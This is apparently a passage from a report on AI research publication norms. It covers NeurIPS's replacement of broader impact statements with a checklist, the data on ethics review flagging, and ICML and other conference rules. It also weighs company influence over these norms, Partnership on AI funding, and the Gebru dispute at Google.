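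The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI includes an entry on the guidance, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. Partnership on AI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* lists a November 2024 article on what the European Union could learn from the guidance for its own guidelines. Neither shows that a company changed a release because of the guidance.

In a later report on what happens after a model's release, the Partnership on AI argued that tests done before release do not directly show whether the model is safe in a complex society. It also found that the field lacked norms for collecting and sharing information about a model's effects, and that it was hard to decide who should do this. A later study, summarized by AIhub, checked whether model providers followed four practices, such as reporting incidents and sharing information on how people use their models. Several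 leading organizations were working out what to share, but the rest were slow to follow. More information had become available about usage and possible effects on jobs, but the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remained unknown.

Staged release depends on that missing information, because a developer is supposed to learn from each stage before starting the next. If nobody counts the harms, a developer who hears of none after the first stage can't tell whether the model is safe or the harms went unnoticed.

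## 2021 onward: the checklist replaces the statement

In March 2021, the new NeurIPS program chairs replaced the conference's compulsory broader impact statement with a paper checklist of questions on reproducibility, limitations, ethics and societal impact. Two months later, the Partnership on AI (PAI) asked conferences to make considering the consequences of research part of peer review.

### What changed in March 2021

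Every author had to complete the checklist, answering each question "yes", "no" or "n/a". Beygelzimer and colleagues wrote that "yes" was generally the better answer, but that they expected some authors to answer "no" and would not reject a paper for it. Authors could justify an answer briefly or leave it unexplained. A team could therefore satisfy the rule by stating truthfully that it had not discussed any harm.

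Authors could discuss harm anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted toward the page limit. The chairs raised that limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space for societal impact first. Even so, a paragraph on misuse took up space that authors could have used for a figure or part of a proof.

The chairs also narrowed the subject to negative impact, but in the sample of 231 statements from 2021 that Liu and colleagues analysed, 84 still discussed benefits, usually alongside the harms.

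The chairs said they had read the 2020 authors' survey responses, listened to the December workshop on broader impacts and talked to researchers inside and outside the field. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more flexibility in how they wrote about it. They also wanted to keep the burden small. They built the checklist into the paper template, hoping authors would notice the questions while they were still writing. Reviewers would get explicit instructions to reward authors for being open about possible harm.

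The switch to a checklist addressed complaints from 2020. Theorists no longer had to speculate about distant applications, and everyone got a list of examples to consider, including disinformation, surveillance and the environmental impact of training large models.

### Whether this was a retreat

After the checklist replaced the statement in 2021, papers no longer had to discuss societal impact, and far fewer accepted papers did. The discussions in the main text were also shorter, with a median of 113 words compared with 136 for the 2020 statements.

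In 2021, NeurIPS published its ethical criteria for the first time. The 2020 ethics reviewers had worked from guidance that authors could not see, which is partly why Lance Fortnow could not tell what had led to that year's four rejections. The NeurIPS Board asked the general chair, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, to form a committee to write public guidelines. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) describes the result. The first part of the guidelines covers downstream consequences, such as whether a method could directly help to injure living beings or seriously damage the environment. The second covers the research itself, such as whether the data contain personal information or encode bias against a protected group.

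The committee cited PAI among those who had asked for more structure and transparency. This is some evidence that PAI influenced a major conference, but the committee was already at work in March, before PAI's white paper came out.

The ethics review also grew, and the organizers could reasonably cite this as evidence that they had not given up. But the statement requirement applied to every submission, while ethics reviewers mostly see papers that an ordinary reviewer has flagged. If nobody flags a paper, its authors can publish it without discussing its consequences. The case that 2021 was not a retreat therefore depends heavily on whether reviewers flag the right papers.

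### The ethics review of 2021

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organizers recruited 105 ethics reviewers. When an ordinary reviewer flagged a paper, an algorithm assigned it to two ethics reviewers with suitable expertise, who joined the discussion and could exchange comments with the authors. The ethics reviewers could not reject a paper, but the program chairs could in extreme cases.

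In 2021, reviewers flagged about 265 of 9,122 submissions, while only 13 papers had reached the ethics reviewers in 2020. Much of the increase came from the organizers' decision to stop limiting ethics review to papers with strong technical reviews. They thought researchers whose papers were rejected could learn from the comments too, and called the process "educational, not prohibitive".

The outcomes were mild, and ethics reviewers often asked only for more discussion. Sometimes they wanted a further experiment, a different dataset or limits on who could get the code. The chairs accepted eight papers on conditions, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected one because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due, though a journal could have given them another six months. The organizers initially forgot to include a new datasets track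 in the ethics review. After they added it, reviewers flagged ten of its papers, and one was rejected partly on ethical grounds.

The ethics reviewers found a wide range of problems. Some authors had built systems that generate faces or voices without considering how people might use them to deceive. Others had used image collections that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. A few described attacks on systems in public use without first properly warning the organizations concerned, which is the basic duty in coordinated disclosure.

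The organizers had not predicted this mix of concerns very well. Of the 105 ethics reviewers, 92 had expertise in bias and discrimination, but ordinary reviewers flagged only 34 papers for it. They flagged 52 papers for harmful applications and 51 for privacy and security. Legal questions came up in 28 papers, and only 13 ethics reviewers were qualified to answer them.

### What 882 papers showed about flagging

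That year the program chairs also tested the consistency of peer review by having two independent committees review the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 of them for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both.

If the second committee had chosen its 22 papers at random from the 882, each of the first committee's 23 papers would have had a 22 in 882 chance of being on both lists. The expected overlap would then have been 23 × 22 ÷ 882, or about 0.6 papers. The actual overlap was three, and an overlap of three or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The flags therefore probably did reflect something about the papers.

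Ethics flags were not reliable between the two committees. If one committee flagged a paper, the chance that the other had flagged it too was only about 13%. The committees flagged 42 different papers between them, and for 39 of those, whether the paper faced an ethics review depended on which committee it was assigned to. Across the conference, 97% of flagged papers had a flag from only one reviewer.

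Bengio and colleagues found evidence that reviewers were both flagging harmless papers and missing troubling ones. Their percentages imply that, among papers that received two ethics reviews, both ethics reviewers saw a problem in about 39%, neither did in about 35%, and they disagreed about the remaining 26%. Some reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. Others had flagged suspected plagiarism, which was on the form by mistake and was not the ethics reviewers' responsibility.

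The program chairs searched the submissions for keywords late in the process and found papers that no reviewer had flagged. Some were about surveillance or generating faces or voices, and some used withdrawn datasets.

A method that ecologists use to count fish gives a rough estimate of how many papers that deserved an ethics review were missed. The estimate assumes that a third of the flags were mistaken, which leaves about 15 sound flags from one committee and 14 from the other, and that all three shared flags were sound. The second committee therefore caught three of the 15 papers that the first had correctly flagged, or a fifth. If it caught the same share of all papers that deserved a review, its 14 sound flags imply a total of about 70, or 8% of the 882. Each committee had flagged less than 3%. The estimate is very imprecise, because it would have been about 105 with two shared papers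 instead of three, and about 53 with four. Still, it suggests that most papers that deserved an ethics review did not get one.

The language-technology conference NAACL reported a higher flag rate in 2021. Its reviewers flagged 143 of 1,797 main-track papers, or 8%, after the ethics committee gave them specific questions to consider. The questions may have raised the rate, but language researchers may also work with people's data more often. Some of these flags were spurious too, and the committee's chairs removed those in the three tracks they oversaw. That left 113 papers for 38 ethics reviewers from 22 countries, none of whom assessed a paper from their own country. Of the 30 papers still being considered for acceptance, the chairs recommended accepting 11 unchanged, accepting 15 with conditions, and rejecting four.

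NeurIPS also accepted a smaller share of flagged papers, 16% compared with 25.6% overall. The chairs rejected only one paper explicitly on ethical grounds, so something else must explain most of the gap. Perhaps weak papers were more likely to be flagged, or perhaps reviewers with ethical concerns gave lower scores.

### What the ethics reviewers asked for

Liu and colleagues, including researchers from Northeastern and Northwestern universities, read all 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. The reviews of 215 rejected papers remained private, so the sample mostly shows what ethics reviewers wrote about accepted papers.

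Reviewers raised questions of policy and paperwork in 21 of the 96 reviews, such as missing evidence that an oversight board had approved a study of people. In 67, they raised questions that needed more judgement. One reviewer warned that voice conversion could help white supremacists harass people, and another warned that a method for identifying individuals from their decisions would interest marketers and the police.

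The reviewers mostly asked authors to write more. They recommended adding material in 64 reviews and removing something in only six. In 49 reviews they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 26 they asked for steps to reduce the harm, though discussing possible safeguards could count as such a step. One reviewer told authors they did not have to "fix" the concerns but should be able to explain how those concerns affected the value of their model. A more demanding reviewer advised a team to drop its experiments on predicting whether people are attractive.

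In 14 reviews, ethics reviewers attributed the problem to a whole subfield, and some then excused the paper they were reviewing. One argued that a single set of authors should not have to answer for two established but questionable image datasets. That is fair to the authors, who did not create the practice, but if every ethics reviewer reasons this way, nobody has to answer for the datasets.

Authors seemed cooperative, replying to 56 of the 96 reviews and accepting at least some of the suggestions each time. One team agreed to replace a withdrawn dataset, explaining that it had used the data only because an earlier paper had. However, the chairs checked whether authors had kept their promises only for conditionally accepted papers. Nishi's team later found that authors at ICLR often dropped such concessions after a rejection, so the replies are weak evidence of lasting change.

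### The reviews of 2022 and 2023

For NeurIPS 2022, the organizers invited 328 people to serve as ethics reviewers, and 128 agreed. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, reported 419 flagged papers in the main track. The form had no space for comments, and for 115 of these papers reviewers had not chosen a category of concern. Someone had to read all 115 to look for a problem, and 103 apparently had none. A compulsory text box might have prevented these false alarms, which made up about a quarter of all flags.

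Problems were more common in the datasets track, where ethics reviewers confirmed an issue in 31 of 81 flagged papers. This is unsurprising, because papers that introduce datasets raise questions of consent, privacy and copyright that theoretical papers do not. The ethics chairs considered the issues in four of the 31 papers severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

NeurIPS (2023) later gave different figures for 2022, with 362 flagged papers in the main track and 112 in the datasets track, or 474 in total. Neither report explains the difference. The total for 2023 was 502. The table uses the later figures for 2022 and covers only the main track, because the 2021 count covered only that track.

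| Year | Main-track submissions | Flagged for ethics review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 362 | 3.5% |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | 3.2% |

Across both tracks, the flag rate fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023. Most of the fall came from the datasets track, where the rate dropped from 25% to 11%. That may mean better datasets, but reviewers also had to name at least one area of concern in 2023, which would have discouraged careless flags in the main track. The 2023 chairs took the overall fall as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, which the data hardly support. Given the consistency experiment, small changes in the flag rate probably reflect how reviewers behave more than what papers contain.

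The 2023 chairs also reported that the share of flagged main-track papers with concerns about discrimination and bias had nearly tripled, from 13.0% to 33.7%. They seem to have divided the 2023 count by the 2022 total. With the correct total, the share is about 31%. Part of the rise must come from the new requirement to name an area.

Nishi and colleagues counted 107 flagged submissions at ICLR in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. The counts do not adjust for growth in the number of papers.

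The NeurIPS process may have had more effect outside the conference. Luccioni and colleagues reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford University had started internal ethics reviews to help decide which projects to approve, and had cited NeurIPS as an impetus. This is the organizers' own account, though, and they did not describe what the internal reviews changed.

### The Code of Ethics

NeurIPS released a provisional Code of Ethics in 2022 and the formal version in 2023. The code covers the treatment of people and data during research, downstream consequences, and ways to reduce harm. NeurIPS (2026) reprints it in that year's handbook for authors and reviewers.

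A few provisions of the NeurIPS code are mandatory. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. Authors must pay research participants at least the local minimum wage. Most of the rest of the code describes what researchers "should" consider or communicate, such as whether their method could help someone impersonate a public figure.

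The code also includes ideas from the disputes of 2019. Under it, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as making users accept a code of conduct, and anyone who exposes a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. A team submitting a model like GPT-2 to NeurIPS in 2026 has a written norm to follow, which OpenAI didn't have when it withheld GPT-2, but the code sets no threshold for high risk.

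NeurIPS may revoke a paper's publication, inform the authors' institutions and share their names with other conferences, but in practice it is much more lenient. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive, with rejection reserved for rare, gross violations of the code. In past cases, it gave authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. The weapons rule also depends on a paper's primary goal, so a method for tracking fast-moving objects would pass if it was intended mainly for sports broadcasts.

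### The statement survives at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a close counterpart of NeurIPS, moved in the opposite direction and had introduced a compulsory impact statement by February 2024, according to *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*. The wording closely followed the 2020 NeurIPS rule, and the section again did not count toward the page limit.

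For its 2026 conference, ICML kept the requirement but offered two sentences that authors may copy word for word. The sentences state that the work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML intends them for papers whose effects are already well known. It warns that ethics reviewers will see the statement if someone flags the paper, which gives authors whose work is risky a small reason to write their own.

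In 2018, Hecht and colleagues thought that even a stock paragraph was better than no statement, but they had in mind one about the harms of a line of research. ICML's two sentences don't mention any harms. An author can now comply at NeurIPS by answering "no" and at ICML by pasting in those sentences, and neither requires much thought about consequences.

Jessica Hullman, who mocked the ICML sentences in that 2024 post, proposed that authors cite existing critical research on their topic in their related-work sections. Researchers already know how to find and cite papers, and reviewers are used to objecting when a citation is missing. One commenter replied that authors would cite any critical paper they could find at the deadline, and that a few early critiques would be cited forever regardless of quality. Hullman conceded that the idea could create extra work but was less pessimistic. Both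 of the commenter's predictions seem likely, but even a poor citation gives a curious reader somewhere to start.

ICML adapted its ethical rules from the NeurIPS code but set a narrower duty. *Research Ethics* requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, data or application, but does not require them to fully address speculative uses of a general-purpose method. The narrower duty would have pleased the theorists who complained in 2020. It also leaves out much of what worried people about GPT-2, a general-purpose method whose uses nobody could list in advance.

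Since at least 2025, ICML has told authors who use datasets containing copyrighted material to acknowledge and address this in the impact statement, so the two stock sentences are not enough for them.

### Language, vision and security conferences

NAACL's 2022 checklist for language researchers drew largely on the NeurIPS one, according to *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, and authors had to complete it for their papers to be eligible. Earlier organizers had found the ethics flags inconsistent and late, and NAACL's program chairs hoped a checklist would make reviewers more consistent and prompt everyone to consider ethics earlier.

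CVPR, the main computer vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work concretely, according to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022).

Computer security conferences have become stricter than either. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) compared the 2026 rules of six of them and found that all six can reject a paper for breaking their ethics rules. USENIX, the most demanding, requires a titled ethics section that analyses who might be affected, weighs benefits against harms and describes how the authors reduced the harms. Even so, USENIX and one other conference ask authors to discuss misuse only in some cases, and the other four do not mention it.

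### The NeurIPS rules in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS never brought back the compulsory section, but it made the checklist stricter. Under the 2025 template, which *FormCoach* (2025) reproduces, the organizers reject any paper that lacks a checklist before it reaches review. Authors must justify every answer in a sentence or two, even "n/a", and the final checklist appears with the published paper. Both the justifications and the published copy were optional in 2021.

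In 2023 the question on impact still concerned only negative effects. By 2024 authors had to answer whether their paper discussed both positive and negative effects, according to the text in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024). Under that guidance, much foundational research has no particular application, but authors should point out any direct path to a harmful one. For example, a better image generator could be used to produce deepfakes for disinformation.

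| Rule | 2020 | 2021 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate impact section | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Effects in question | Good and bad | Bad | Good and bad |
| Discussion of impact counts toward page limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main text at submission | 8 pages | 9 pages | 9 pages |
| Checklist answers on impact | None | Justification optional | Justification required |
| Checklist in the published paper | None | Encouraged | Required |

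In 2020, NeurIPS reviewers had to keep ethical concerns out of their overall score. The 2026 review form reserves the two highest scores for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations and lists such considerations among the reasons for the two lowest. Reviewers who flag a paper must not lower its score before the ethics reviewers have responded.

The handbook's guidance is not entirely consistent. Its instructions to reviewers say that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a ground for rejection. But a note on the review form lists failure to discuss a method's dual-use implications as an example of a clear ethical concern, for which the organizers may ask for a revision or reject the paper. A team with a risky method could answer "no" in good faith and still have its paper rejected for the omission. That is close to what PAI recommended in 2021, but authors would have to read the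 reviewers' instructions to learn about it.

The threshold for flagging a paper has also risen. In 2021 the organizers wanted ethics reviewers to educate as many authors as possible. Under the 2026 instructions, reviewers should flag a paper only for a concern that would justify rejection if correct. This should mean fewer false alarms, but also less advice for authors whose papers have smaller problems. NeurIPS also lets authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers, so outsiders may find it harder to repeat Liu and colleagues' study.

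### How authors treat the current rules

The checklist can require little of authors, as one recent answer shows. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answered "no" to the question on impact. Its explanation was that it briefly mentioned one benefit, discouraging researchers from running tests until a result looks significant, and did not address any negative effects. This is honest, and the paper may well be harmless. But under the guidance, authors who answer "no" should explain why they left the subject out, and this response confirmed the omission without giving a reason.

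*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* criticizes NeurIPS for addressing impact through a long checklist that readers never see, and argues that such lists make researchers think of ethics as bureaucracy. The checklist now appears with the paper, so the first criticism is partly out of date, but it comes after the references, where few people are likely to read it.

The largest study of how authors fill in such a checklist is *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026). EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, published the checklists of all the papers it accepted in 2025, and the study collected 3,214 of them, with 73,922 answers. It found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work, even though the question about risks is in the mandatory part of the checklist. When authors answered "no" to a question, 44.9% of their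 justifications were empty, very brief or otherwise poor. About 6% of the checklists contained contradictory answers, for example to a general question and its follow-ups.

These figures are probably somewhat harsh, because a brief justification can be adequate and some papers carry little risk. The contradictions are harder to excuse, since they suggest that authors were not reading the questions. Jinnath and Zhao also cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. This may be because better papers can truthfully answer "yes" more often, but authors who notice the pattern have a reason to tick "yes" whether or not it is true. Jinnath and Zhao's proposed remedies include a minimum word count, which would end empty answers but could easily produce longer stock ones.

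Requiring a section does at least get authors to write something. Language conferences began requiring a section on limitations in 2022, and *What Limits Us?* (2026) reports that only 95 of 16,067 papers published since then, or 0.6%, lacked one. When NeurIPS made discussions of impact optional, about a third of papers included one. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of a requirement, because scientists are much more used to admitting the technical limits of their work than to predicting its effects on society.

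Security researchers view compulsory sections more favourably. In interviews for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of security and privacy conferences, participants thought that such sections made authors reflect and added little burden, because authors got an extra page for them. Junior researchers could also learn from other people's sections when planning their own studies. Some sections were vague, but one senior participant expected this to improve with time. Interviewees worried, as people had at NeurIPS, that technically minded reviewers would overlook ethical problems. Two senior participants recalled a service that authors could consult about the ethics of a paper, much like the pool of advisers PAI had once suggested. The service closed because few people used it.

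## How far company researchers shaped the norms

Company employees filled seven of the ten general chair and program chair posts at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021, when the conference introduced its broader impact statement and then replaced it with a checklist. They also made up about a third of the people the Partnership on AI (PAI) thanked for help with its white paper. But university researchers made most of the original proposals, and there is little evidence that company employees shaped the rules to favour their employers. The companies had more influence through their control over what they published.

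Company researchers had influence if a rule came out differently because of them. Counting the company researchers involved measures only their presence, and the published accounts do not record who argued for what. The best remaining evidence is who first proposed each idea, who could decide on it and who paid.

### Who held the posts

The table shows where each person worked at the time. Press releases from NeurIPS (2020) and NeurIPS (2021) name the chairs' employers.

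| Person | Role at NeurIPS | Employer at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo Larochelle | General chair, 2020 | Google |
| Marc'Aurelio Ranzato | Program chair, 2020; general chair, 2021 | Facebook, then DeepMind from August 2021 |
| Raia Hadsell | Program chair, 2020 | DeepMind |
| Maria-Florina Balcan | Program chair, 2020 | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Hsuan-Tien Lin | Program chair, 2020 | National Taiwan University |
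| Iason Gabriel | Ethics review lead, 2020; guidelines committee, 2021 | DeepMind |
| Alina Beygelzimer | Program chair and guidelines committee, 2021 | Yahoo |
| Yann Dauphin | Program chair, 2021 | Google |
| Percy Liang | Program chair, 2021 | Stanford University |
| Jennifer Wortman Vaughan | Program chair, 2021 | Microsoft |
| Samy Bengio | Guidelines committee and ethics review chair, 2021 | Google until 28 April 2021, then Apple |
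| Deborah Raji | Guidelines committee and ethics review chair, 2021 | Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Kate Crawford | Guidelines committee, 2021 | Microsoft and the University of Southern California |
| Jeanne Fromer | Guidelines committee, 2021 | New York University |
| Amanda Levendowski | Guidelines committee, 2021 | Georgetown University |

Employment dates matter most for Ranzato, who helped run the conference in both years. Ranzato (2026) gives Facebook as his employer until June 2021, so he was still there when the program chairs announced the checklist in March. Counting from the conference's website gives a different answer, because NeurIPS's *Organizers* page for 2020 lists Ranzato and Larochelle under later jobs, Ranzato at DeepMind and Larochelle at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The same page describes Lin as a consultant to Appier, a marketing technology company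 where he had been chief data scientist until 2019. He counts here as a university researcher, but a stricter reader might count him as a company researcher.

Eight of the 15 people worked only for companies, and a ninth, Crawford, worked for both a company and a university. Six of the eight spent at least part of the two years at Google or DeepMind, which have the same parent company.

In its white paper, the Partnership on AI thanked nine people for significant contributions and 20 more for feedback and ideas. The next table compares these groups with those at NeurIPS.

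| Group | Company only | Company and university | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS general and program chairs, 2020 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| NeurIPS general and program chairs, 2021 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| NeurIPS ethics guidelines committee, 2021 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Main contributors to PAI's white paper | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| People who gave PAI feedback | 6 | 2 | 12 |

The "Neither" category includes universities, nonprofits, a government body, an independent researcher and a journal editor employed by the publisher Springer Nature. The two main contributors from technology companies were Grace Abuhamad, who had surveyed NeurIPS authors and by then worked for ServiceNow, and Ben Zevenbergen of Google. The eight company employees who gave feedback included three from Google or DeepMind, three from Microsoft, and Miles Brundage of OpenAI. OpenAI is counted as a company here because it had added a for-profit arm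 in 2019; counting it as a nonprofit would reduce the total to seven.

### How this compares with the authors

Company researchers were a large part of the field, so many of them would have ended up on committees anyway. PAI noted in 2021 that many authors and peer reviewers worked in corporate laboratories, citing Meding and Hagendorff's *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020).

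For comparison, the dataset of Ashurst and colleagues shows that company researchers alone wrote 6% of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2020. Another 32% had both company and university affiliations, so about 38% involved a company. *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* (Yuan, 2020) reports that Google was the most common affiliation, appearing on 169 of 1,903 papers (9%), ahead of Stanford with 104 and MIT with 98.

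Nine people served as general or program chair over the two years, and six of them worked for companies. If NeurIPS had drawn nine chairs at random from a pool in which 38% worked for companies, it would have picked six or more company employees about 8% of the time. The real share was probably smaller, because a paper with nine professors and one Google engineer counts towards the 38%. Company researchers seem over-represented among the chairs, though with so few people this could be chance. Conferences also choose senior researchers as chairs, and companies had hired many of them.

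Ten of the 29 people thanked in PAI's white paper (34%) worked for technology companies, slightly below the companies' share of papers.

### Who proposed the rules and who could decide

Most of the early ideas came from universities. The 2018 proposal to assess risks before publication had 26 authors, 17 of whom gave a university affiliation. Nine of the 12 computer scientists who proposed impact statements listed only a university. Staged release is the main exception, since OpenAI developed it for one of its own models.

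Beygelzimer and colleagues credit several sources for the 2021 checklist, including ACM guidance, a reproducibility checklist and "model cards", short documents that describe a trained model's performance and limits. VentureBeat (2020) attributes model cards to Google. Company researchers had thus supplied some of the tools, but this is weak evidence that the checklist favoured companies, because model cards make it easier for outsiders to see what is wrong with a company's model.

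The people who wrote the final wording had more power than those who had the idea. The four program chairs of 2020, two of whom worked for companies, dropped much of the rigour that Hecht and colleagues had wanted. They also gave themselves the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, which Hecht and colleagues had opposed. Chairs trying to protect their employers' papers would have had little reason to add that right, so the loss of rigour doesn't by itself show that companies softened the proposal.

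Bengio and colleagues explain that the four program chairs and the two ethics review chairs decided jointly on the one ethical rejection of 2021. Four of those six people worked for companies, which gave company researchers a majority. Without knowing whose paper was rejected, nobody can say whether the decision helped or hurt a company.

According to Bengio and colleagues, the NeurIPS Board gave Ranzato the mandate to form the ethics guidelines committee, and its members commented on the guidelines. The Board was not a separate academic body checking the chairs. Ranzato's résumé dates his membership from 2021, and ICLR's short biography *Samy Bengio* lists Bengio as a member too. The mandate shows that the guidelines were official conference business, but not whether academics or company researchers pushed for them.

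The best test of company influence at NeurIPS is the decision to replace the statement with a checklist, which made the rule much easier to satisfy. The new chairs said they were responding to authors, most of whom worked at universities. That explains the change better than the number of company employees among the five chairs, which rose only from three to four that year. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, academics and company researchers disliked the "broader impact" framing about equally, and theorists made some of the loudest complaints. A committee made up entirely of professors might well have made the same change.

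Companies may also have influenced the norms as sponsors. At the 2020 conference, leading sponsors gave talks and demonstrations in an exhibition. But according to NeurIPS's *Thirty-fifth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2021) page, there were no sponsorships for the 2021 conference, the one for which the organizers relaxed the rule. Sponsors could still have had some influence, because the organizers may not have known this in March and would want sponsors back later.

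### Who paid for the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI (PAI) later had funders besides the six companies that made its founding grants. An earlier version of its governance page names six philanthropic funders, including the Ford, Knight and MacArthur foundations. PAI's tax return, *Form 990 (2020)* (2023), reports $7.7 million in revenue for its programmes and $5.3 million in spending on them. Neither figure shows how much came from companies. *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) still describes the organization's income as contributions from philanthropy and companies.

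The Partnership on AI (PAI) had 98 partners by early 2021, according to the annual report it published that February. Only 17 were companies, compared with 52 nonprofits, 26 academic institutions and three media organizations. Companies had a much larger share of the board. PAI's *Meet the Team* page from about that time lists 13 board members, seven of them from Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Google and DeepMind shared a seat, so the companies had six seats. The other members were five people from outside organizations and PAI's acting director, Rebecca Finlay. OpenAI, which had held one of the nonprofit seats on the first board, was no longer a member. Companies were not the only funders on the board, since the MacArthur Foundation also funded PAI and had a seat.

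The Partnership on AI (PAI) says that its directors approve its overall research and strategy, though they do not decide what individual projects conclude. They also approve every new member. A board with those powers could keep a subject off the agenda without editing any report. There is no sign that it did so here, since PAI spent two years on publication norms and its white paper warned that companies might write about minor risks to distract from their core business.

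PAI addressed its white paper to researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It said it left out others, such as product managers and policymakers, because the chosen groups were closest to peer review, and because they were already well represented in PAI's community and had been the most active in its meetings. The second reason is practical, but it means that the people who came to the meetings shaped the scope of the advice. Most of them were researchers, whether they worked at a university or at Google. People who decide when a company launches a product were apparently less involved, and PAI asked little of them in its recommendations.

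### What authors had to disclose about money

In 2020 NeurIPS also introduced a rule about financial interests, which VentureBeat thought might help show the role of large technology companies in the field. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* has two questions for authors whose papers are accepted, both covering the 36 months before submission. The first concerns outside support for the work itself, including grants, scholarships, donated graphics chips and free cloud computing. The second concerns other financial relationships, however small, that people might think had influenced the paper, such as a part-time job, a lecture fee or travel money.

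Reviewers and area chairs never see the disclosure, because it could reveal who wrote the paper. Authors add it to the final version, so it can inform readers but has no effect on whether the conference accepts the work.

The rule reveals more about professors than about company employees. A professor who spends one day a week at Google and trains a model on chips donated by Nvidia has to disclose both facts, which readers might otherwise never have learned. A full-time Google employee who wrote a paper using Google's computers received no third-party support, so the answer to the first question adds nothing to the affiliation printed under the title. Neither question covers whether the employer read the paper before submission, asked for changes or could have stopped it.

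PAI noticed this gap in 2021. It suggested a new norm that authors describe their funding more explicitly and report any edits their company had made, though it conceded that somebody would have to work out how to enforce this. ACM FAccT, a smaller conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, adopted something close to it. It requires authors to describe, in a *funding sources disclosure*, the role of each employer, funder or sponsor in designing the study, obtaining and analysing the data, reviewing or approving the manuscript, and deciding to submit it. As at NeurIPS, the disclosure appears only in the final version. By 2022 ACM FAccT also told authors to interpret "financial interests" broadly and to list a relationship whenever they were unsure.

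NeurIPS still required a funding disclosure in 2026, and the first question was still about third-party support. The conference did not adopt a suggestion from Roger Grosse, an academic critic of the 2020 impact statement, that corporate sponsors publish their own statements. That would have put more pressure on companies than any measure the conference adopted.

### Timnit Gebru and control over company papers

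A dispute at Google showed that the disclosure rule did not address a company's power to stop its researchers from publishing. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the company's Ethical AI team. In late 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She left in December. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell the following February.

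Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings* reports that Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had questioned how Google reviewed papers and handled diversity, and that at least two engineers had already resigned in protest over Gebru's departure. Samy Bengio, the two women's manager, announced his resignation on 6 April 2021 (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*, 2021). By 4 May he had a new job leading an AI research unit at Apple (The Next Web, *Apple snaps up ex-Google AI leader who quit*, 2021).

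The case matters here because it shows that a company can step in before a conference does. A conference's ethics reviewers can comment only on a paper they receive. An employer can object earlier, and if the researchers give in, outsiders never learn that there was a paper. PAI's first recommendation was that researchers disclose more about possible harm than a conference demands, which they can do only if they are free to. Its fourth, that research leaders praise people who point out harm, depends on leaders who want to hear about it. PAI mentioned "recent events" that had raised concern about company influence over papers and about how much academic freedom company researchers could expect, but left the problem for further work.

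One dispute cannot show how often this happens. Google employees wrote or co-wrote 169 accepted papers that year, and there is no public count of the papers that Google's reviewers stopped or changed. A company can also have good reasons for an internal review, and PAI wanted research leaders to start them. But a company can use the same procedure to stop a dangerous result or an embarrassing one, and companies rarely published details of how their reviews worked.

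Bengio's case also makes the affiliation counts harder to interpret. He strongly supported Gebru and Mitchell, according to The Next Web, and he moved from Google to Apple in the same spring that he helped write the NeurIPS guidelines. The table correctly lists him as a company researcher, but readers can't infer his views on company control from that. Raji, his co-chair on the ethics review, was not affiliated with a technology company and had supported the 2020 rule partly because industry moved research into products so quickly.

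### Papers and products

A critic could set aside the committees and judge the norms of 2020 and 2021 by their results. The norms created work for people who wrote papers. A doctoral student with a new theorem had to consider its effects on society, while a company could launch a face recognition service without answering any questions from NeurIPS or PAI. Developers also still made the decisions about releasing their models. Salesforce, for instance, asked PAI's experts to review CTRL but did not have to follow their advice.

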